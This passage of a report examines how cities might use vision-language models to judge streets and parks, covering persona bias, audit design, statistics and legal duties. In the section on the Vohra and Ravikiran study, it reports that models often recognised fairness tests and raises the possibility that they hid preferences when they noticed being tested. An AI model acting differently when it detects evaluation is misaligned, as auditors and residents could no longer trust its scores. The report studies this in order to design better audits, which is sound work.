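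With only 25 people, smaller differences mean little. The 59% who preferred the delivery robot could easily be a minority in a larger sample. The personas' answers were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the comparison between a delivery robot and an empty street with the left and right images swapped, Qwen made the same choice 52% of the time and Gemma 61%, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

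In both models, personas aged 70 or over chose the delivery robot over an empty street about half as often as the youngest personas did. This is plausible, since a robot on the pavement is a tripping hazard, but the survey had no respondents over 60 to check this against. A council would be most tempted to simulate the people it has trouble reaching, but it has the least evidence that the simulation works for them.

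### Green space to fund or clear

Planners who use a model's judgements of attractiveness to decide which green spaces to keep could lose places that residents like. If Łódź cleared every informal green space that GPT-4o labelled unattractive, it would remove about 29 of the 36 that residents had told interviewers they liked.

The city might also fail to improve bad parks, because GPT-4o positively rated about 35 of the 44 formal spaces that residents disliked. Comparing average ratings across districts would not reveal either error unless one district had more wasteland than another.

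Choosing where to plant trees is a safer use of these models, because tree cover is a physical quantity. But cities can often measure it directly from aerial and satellite data. In Phoenix, GPT-4o's estimates explained only 40% of the variation in mapped tree cover, so a city that already has a tree-cover map has little reason to replace it with a model's estimates.

### An unstated observer or a simulated one

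Even when a prompt leaves out demographics, the model's judgements still reflect some observer's viewpoint, so a city using this neutral prompt may adopt a viewpoint it never chose. Naming an observer in the prompt makes the viewpoint explicit, but the model may then apply a stereotype, and planners may feel they no longer have to ask the people concerned.

There are good reasons to use the neutral prompt. It applies one standard to every street, officials can explain it, and nobody has to decide what a Black or elderly resident supposedly thinks. If a persona only makes the model stricter everywhere, a city with a fixed budget would improve the same streets with or without it. But GPT-5.1's ranking of cities did change under the female persona, so some places would gain and others lose depending on the prompt.

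Supporters of simulation can answer that surveys also miss people. The Huddersfield volunteers selected themselves, and the Seoul survey included nobody over 60. Beneduce and colleagues add that AI agents can now complete online surveys and pass the usual checks for false respondents, so a survey may unintentionally include simulated people. A plan based on a rough guess at what wheelchair users think might also be better than one that ignores them.

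If no wheelchair users answer a survey, a council can see that and go and find some. If a model is prompted to answer as a wheelchair user instead, its answers look like survey data, and the council may stop looking for real respondents. Such personas are therefore more useful for finding decisions that depend on the observer than for making those decisions. If a lighting plan changes when the prompt describes a woman, the council has a reason to ask women about those streets. Beneduce and colleagues likewise recommend using personas to diagnose a model, not to replace survey respondents.

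### Legal duties in late 2026

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many run by cities. Justice Department rules used to cover disparate impact too, where a practice harms one group more than others without intent to discriminate. The department removed that liability on 10 December 2025, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation has since made the same change to its Title VI rules, which affects cities that repair streets with its grants.

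Intentional discrimination remains unlawful, as the National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) notes. A city that put residents' race in a prompt to decide which streets to repair could still face a claim. If its model gave Hispanic neighbourhoods lower scores without any such instruction, the city would face less risk of action by these two departments, though the harm to residents would be just as great.

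European law depends less on intent. The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 requires member states to prohibit indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public, including housing. It is less clear that choosing which streets to repair counts as such a service. Most duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives public benefits, and the list does not explicitly include rating streets or parks.

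In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination and covers age, sex and disability as well as race. It also requires public authorities to consider how their decisions affect equality between these groups. A council that used a model to choose streets for new lighting would have to consider the effect on women, older people and disabled people before deciding, whether or not the model's prompt mentioned them.

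## How to audit a model for demographic differences in place ratings

A council can test a model before using it to choose streets. Suppose the council has money to light 100 of 500 streets. Staff photograph every street after dark, because a broken lamp looks much like a working one in a daytime picture. A vision-language model scores each street from 0 to 100 for how safe it looks to someone walking alone, and the 100 lowest-scoring streets get the lights.

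The city's prompt names the district, and the name may suggest who lives there. The audit therefore tests whether the residents' ethnicity changes the scores, which it should not.

### From prompts to a lighting list

Before running the model, the city writes down the prompt, the answer format, the rule for choosing streets and the smallest change that would matter, say five of the 100 places. The format must be the one the city will use, because a model that treats groups equally when it scores streets one at a time may not do so when it compares them side by side.

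Each photograph then goes to the model with five versions of the prompt, which differ in one sentence. One version describes the residents as mostly Hispanic, one describes them as mostly white, and one gives no information about the area. The last two are placebos, which add either "Bins go out on Tuesdays here" or "Bins go out on Thursdays here". Any added sentence can change a score slightly, and the difference between the two placebo scores shows how much a meaningless detail changes it.

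The city also writes each version in three wordings and runs every prompt five times, in random order and in separate conversations. This comes to 500 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 37,500 answers.

The repeats are necessary because a model can change its answer when nothing else changes. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when six models make decisions about 16 invented patients. Depending on the model, two identical runs gave different decisions in 2.5% to 23.7% of comparisons. Setting the temperature to zero removed the disagreement in three of four models they ran on their own computer, but not in a model they used through a provider. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the disagreement in their main model.

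Counting how many answers change is a poor way to find a small bias. Suppose a street has a 30% chance of making the lighting list under one prompt and a 40% chance under another. The chance that the two prompts disagree about it is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46%

But two runs of the first prompt would disagree 42% of the time and two runs of the second 48%, an average of 45%. A real shift of ten percentage points therefore adds only one percentage point to the disagreement. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the increase is always the square of the shift (0.1² = 0.01).

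The average difference in scores is more sensitive because it keeps the direction of each change. The city can test it street by street with the paired permutation test that Beneduce and colleagues used for cities. The city should also check each district separately, since opposite effects in two districts could cancel out in the overall average.

If the city tests several traits, it has to correct for the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th of m values with 0.05 × k/m. With five traits and p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.024, 0.20 and 0.60, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count as findings. The stricter Bonferroni correction would keep only the first.

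The last step is to turn the scores into lights. Say 200 of the streets are in mostly Hispanic districts. The city draws up one list with every street scored as "mostly white", then replaces the scores of those 200 with their "mostly Hispanic" ones and draws it up again. It does the same with the placebos and with a second run of one prompt. The results might look like this:

| What changes for the 200 streets | Average change in score | Extra places on the list |
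|---|---|---|
| Nothing (second run) | +0.1 | 0 |
| Bin day | −0.4 | 1 |
| Residents' ethnicity | −5.0 | 11 |

At £10,000 a street, adding one sentence about the residents to the prompt changed where the city would spend £110,000. In this example, Hispanic districts get more lights because their streets score lower. If the city used the same scores to plan walking routes, it would direct pedestrians away from those districts.

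A model may also answer more carefully when the prompt states the ethnicity than when it names the district, so the city should repeat the test with district names. The results of that test are harder to interpret because a district's name also carries information about crime. Nguyen and Lin matched neighbourhoods by crime rate for this reason.

An audit's results may not hold after the model changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), models from five providers decided whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Every model favoured founders from elite universities. Of the four models in the September 2025 audit, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Its preference had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. Facchini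 recommends recording the model version with every answer and repeating the audit whenever the model changes, instead of once a year. A city could also repeat the test on a few dozen streets each month to catch unannounced changes.

### How an audit can create its own result

An earlier study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications were identical except for names that suggested a race and gender.

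The models rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked applications in sets of four. These three formats, three domains and four demographic comparisons gave 36 planned tests. None remained significant after correction, and the reversal did not appear.

Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that position matters more, but if an audit had always listed the white applicant first, the effect of position could have looked like racial bias.

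When the four applications in a set differed only in names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby or a similar irrelevant detail, so these ties are weak evidence that the models were treating races fairly or hiding a preference because they had noticed the test. The ties disappeared when the researchers disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality.

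When asked an open-ended question about what a request had been for, the models described 89% of the undisguised racial comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. When the question was multiple choice and included "a test of fairness" as an option, they chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons. But they also chose it for 74% of the sets with no demographic comparison. The multiple-choice question was therefore producing much of the recognition it was meant to measure.

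Vohra and Ravikiran also found that, for one rewording of the instructions, their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with white names 3.43, but the same two sets of applications had already differed by 0.43 under the original wording. The gap disappeared when they compared the same applications. In a small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues, two patient descriptions each seemed to change one prescribing decision in three of four cases, until the researchers found that the prompt they were comparing against had extra wording at that step.

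The numbers from hiring, lending and triage can't be transferred to streets, because Vohra and Ravikiran used text instead of photographs, and names are a weaker signal of race than a sentence such as "You are a Black woman". The design lessons still apply, so the audit must pair every version of the prompt with every street, or one group may get the darker photographs. If the model compares streets side by side, each street should appear equally often in each position. The model should never see the same photograph twice in one conversation with only the residents' ethnicity changed.

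### When "no bias" means something

An audit can find nothing because the model treats groups alike or because the test is too weak. Planting a disparity of known size helps to tell these apart. The city could take the scores from its two bin-day prompts, subtract 2 points from every Tuesday score and run the analysis again. If the analysis doesn't find a gap of about 2 points, it would also miss a real bias of that size. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings:

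| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected disparities of 0.25 or more but could not distinguish the two smaller disparities from zero. The effects in dispute were about the size of those two.

Adding an artificial gap to the scores tests only the statistics. To check that the model's scores respond to an added sentence, the city can include one that should lower them, such as "The street lamps here have been broken for a month". If the scores don't fall, there may be a problem with the prompt.

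Planting also helps to set a threshold in units of the decision. If subtracting 2 points from the streets in Hispanic districts moves about five places on the list, then 2 points is the largest average gap the city can accept. An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out a gap that large. The largest gap still compatible with the data is

bound = size of the measured gap + 1.645 × standard error

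and the model passes if the bound is below the threshold. The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 90% interval, which gives a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model whose true gap is at the threshold.

Suppose two cities test the same model and both measure a gap of −0.4 points, one with 500 streets and the other with 45:

| Streets | Standard error | 95% interval | Bound | Rules out a 2-point gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
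| 500 | 0.6 | −1.6 to 0.8 | 1.4 | Yes |
| 45 | 2.0 | −4.3 to 3.5 | 3.7 | No |

Both audits could truthfully report "no significant difference", but the smaller one cannot rule out a gap nearly twice the threshold, so only the larger one gives the city a reason to trust the model.

Vohra and Ravikiran first tested hiring rankings with 150 sets of candidates, which could rule out only racial gaps larger than 0.174 places. The largest gap in the charity study was 0.067, so a gap of that size remained possible. They report adding more sets after seeing this result. With 750 sets, they could rule out gaps larger than 0.052. Their ranking tests for lending and triage remained too weak to rule out a gap of 0.067.

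A city that can't agree on a threshold can publish the bound and let readers decide whether it is small enough. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, takes this approach so that the result doesn't depend on a margin the researchers chose.

### Comparing the model with residents

If the prompt asks the model to rate a place as a woman or a man would, the correct gap between their ratings may not be zero. The city then has to test demographic fidelity, which is how closely the model's ratings for each group match those of real people in that group. For this test, women and men from the city would score the same photographs, one at a time instead of in pairs.

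Gu and colleagues recommend collecting more than 12 ratings per image when people rate on a scale, according to Urban Analytics Lab's *New paper* (2025). Quintana and colleagues got too few votes from their smaller groups, and they suggest using fewer images or asking fewer questions. If the city used 100 of its 500 streets, asked one question and collected 13 ratings per street from each gender, it would need 2,600 ratings, or 130 people rating 20 streets each.

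Ratings from 13 women and 13 men per street are enough to estimate the average gap across streets, but not the gap on any one street. If individual ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.3, the gap on one street has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. The city should therefore group the streets by type, such as underpasses, park edges and shopping streets, and compare the gaps for each type. For each gap that reappears in a second sample of residents, the city can record whether the model matches, flattens or reverses it, as Zhao and colleagues did.

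A split-half test, like the one proposed for Detroit, would show whether women's ratings agree closely enough to form a shared view that a female persona could match.

A group label may reveal little about how a person will judge a place. In *Passable for Whom?*, Maia, Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues (2026) analysed 8,883 answers from 135 people who use canes, walkers, scooters or wheelchairs, each of whom said whether they could get past in the same 50 street-view scenes. At least 80% of an aid's users agreed in only 36 of the 260 combinations of scene and mobility aid. Among people with canes or walkers, a person's general tendency to say yes or no explained more of the variation in answers (27%) than the scene did (14% and 18%). A prompt such as "You use a walking cane" therefore leaves out most of the information a model would need to predict a particular person's answers.

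Finally, a persona should predict a group's ratings better than a simple rule that uses the same information. If women's scores average 6 points below men's, the city can subtract 6 points from the model's scores for men and check whether the female persona comes closer than these adjusted scores to women's ratings of new streets. Chen ran similar comparisons for personas with low vision, colour blindness or hearing loss, and no persona did better than the simple rule.

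### Changing the photograph instead of the prompt

A city may also want to know which features of a street affect the model's ratings. Correlations can't show this, because streets with broken lamps often have litter and empty shops too. Tang and Law's method from April 2026 changes one feature at a time. One model proposes up to five edits for a scene, such as removing graffiti from a particular wall, and an image editor makes each change. GPT-5.4 then checks that the picture still shows the same place and that the change is realistic, confined to the intended spot and recognisably the one requested. The editor has up to five attempts.

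Of 250 proposed edits, 177 passed. None of the 73 failures convincingly showed the requested change. In 45 of them nothing visible had changed, and in 25 the editor had altered other parts of the scene. When asked to repaint a worn crossing in Santiago, the editor added a new crossing in the foreground, and when asked to make shop windows in Amsterdam more transparent, it turned them black.

Lighting was the hardest feature to edit. Only eight of the proposed lamp repairs (30%) passed, and they changed the safety score by −0.23 on average (95% interval −0.60 to +0.17). This doesn't show that lighting is unimportant, because the scenes came from Quintana and colleagues' survey, which used only daytime photographs, and the scores came from an image model, not from people.

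Edits that pass the check can still distort the results. The checker is a vision-language model, and its instructions allow small changes in tone or texture. If the image editor slightly brightens the whole picture when it adds a lamp, the score may rise because of the brightness rather than the lamp. Auditors should therefore include a placebo edit, such as repainting a green bin blue, and ask people to inspect a sample of the accepted pictures.

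The same method could test whether the residents' apparent race affects a safety score, by changing one pedestrian or the language of a shop sign. The city should compare two edited pictures, rather than an edited picture and the original, so that both contain traces of editing. It should also drop a street from the analysis if either version fails the check. Otherwise the two groups would appear on different streets, the mistake Vohra and Ravikiran found in their own data.

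### Remedies

Telling the model whose view to take is the easiest remedy, but the evidence for it is poor, even in recent models. Chen tested personas in Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on questions about subtitles that viewers from five groups had answered. The personas reproduced none of the differences in seven comparisons where the human groups clearly differed. For example, all 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two lines of subtitles to three, compared with 14 of 27 English viewers, but every persona preferred two. The study did not test judgements of places, but no comparable result for places justifies more confidence.

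Calibration, which adjusts a model's output to fit people's ratings, gives better results. *UrbanAlign* has a model score features such as pavement and lighting, then uses human choices between similar pairs of streets to decide how much each feature should count. This raised average agreement with people's choices across the six Place Pulse questions from 56.7% to 72.2%. Those choices came from Place Pulse's online voters, so a city would have to repeat the process with its own residents. Calibration would also reproduce any prejudice in their ratings, so the test of residents' ethnicity has to be run again afterwards.

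More local data may not always improve a model's predictions. *Wildly Efficient*, a study of how much data a model needs to predict one demographic group's views, found that with more ratings, predictions improved steadily for some qualities but fluctuated for others.

Maia and colleagues calibrated their system to individuals instead of groups. It combines a vision-language model's reading of a scene with a small statistical model, which uses a person's answers about eight scenes to estimate how strict they are and which obstacles matter to them. The table gives the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) for new scenes. Lower scores are better, and giving "yes", "unsure" and "no" equal probability would score 0.667.

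| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Type of mobility aid only | 0.550 |
| Eight answers added to the vision-language model's prompt | 0.562 |
| Eight answers, ignoring the picture | 0.521 |
| Eight answers, full system | 0.479 |

The eight answers were useful, but not when the researchers just put them in the prompt. A city that has collected residents' ratings should therefore use them to fit a statistical correction, rather than assume that the model will learn from examples in the prompt.

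Reporting a range across personas would at least show planners which choices depend on the observer. Suppose a city can light 100 of 500 streets, and 70 make the list under all twelve personas, 60 under some and 370 under none. The city could light the 70 and ask residents which of the 60 should fill the other 30 places. No study seems to have tested whether this leads to better decisions, and the range does not measure how much people disagree. In Chen's subtitle test, people's choices varied 8 to 20 times as much as those of the personas based on them, and one model's personas did not vary at all. The city should also ask residents about a random sample of the 370 streets, since some of those may worry them a lot.

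Maia and colleagues' system gives a better-founded range, because it sets its thresholds using real people's answers. It labels a scene "passable", "blocked" or "depends on you". The thresholds keep each kind of wrong verdict, such as "passable" for someone who would be blocked, to an average of 5% of scenes. The system could give a definite verdict on 27% of scenes without any answers from the person using it, and on 42% with eight answers. It labelled the rest "depends on you".

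The city can leave those cases, and its 60 disputed streets, to human judgement. Mushkani recommends treating a model's ratings as material for discussion, not as measurements. The model could still find missing lamps and overgrown branches in all 500 photographs, and staff could check the results with a light meter. Residents would then decide which dark streets matter most, and their disagreements would be recorded. A street that scores 10 out of 100 may not need a lamp if nobody uses it at night.
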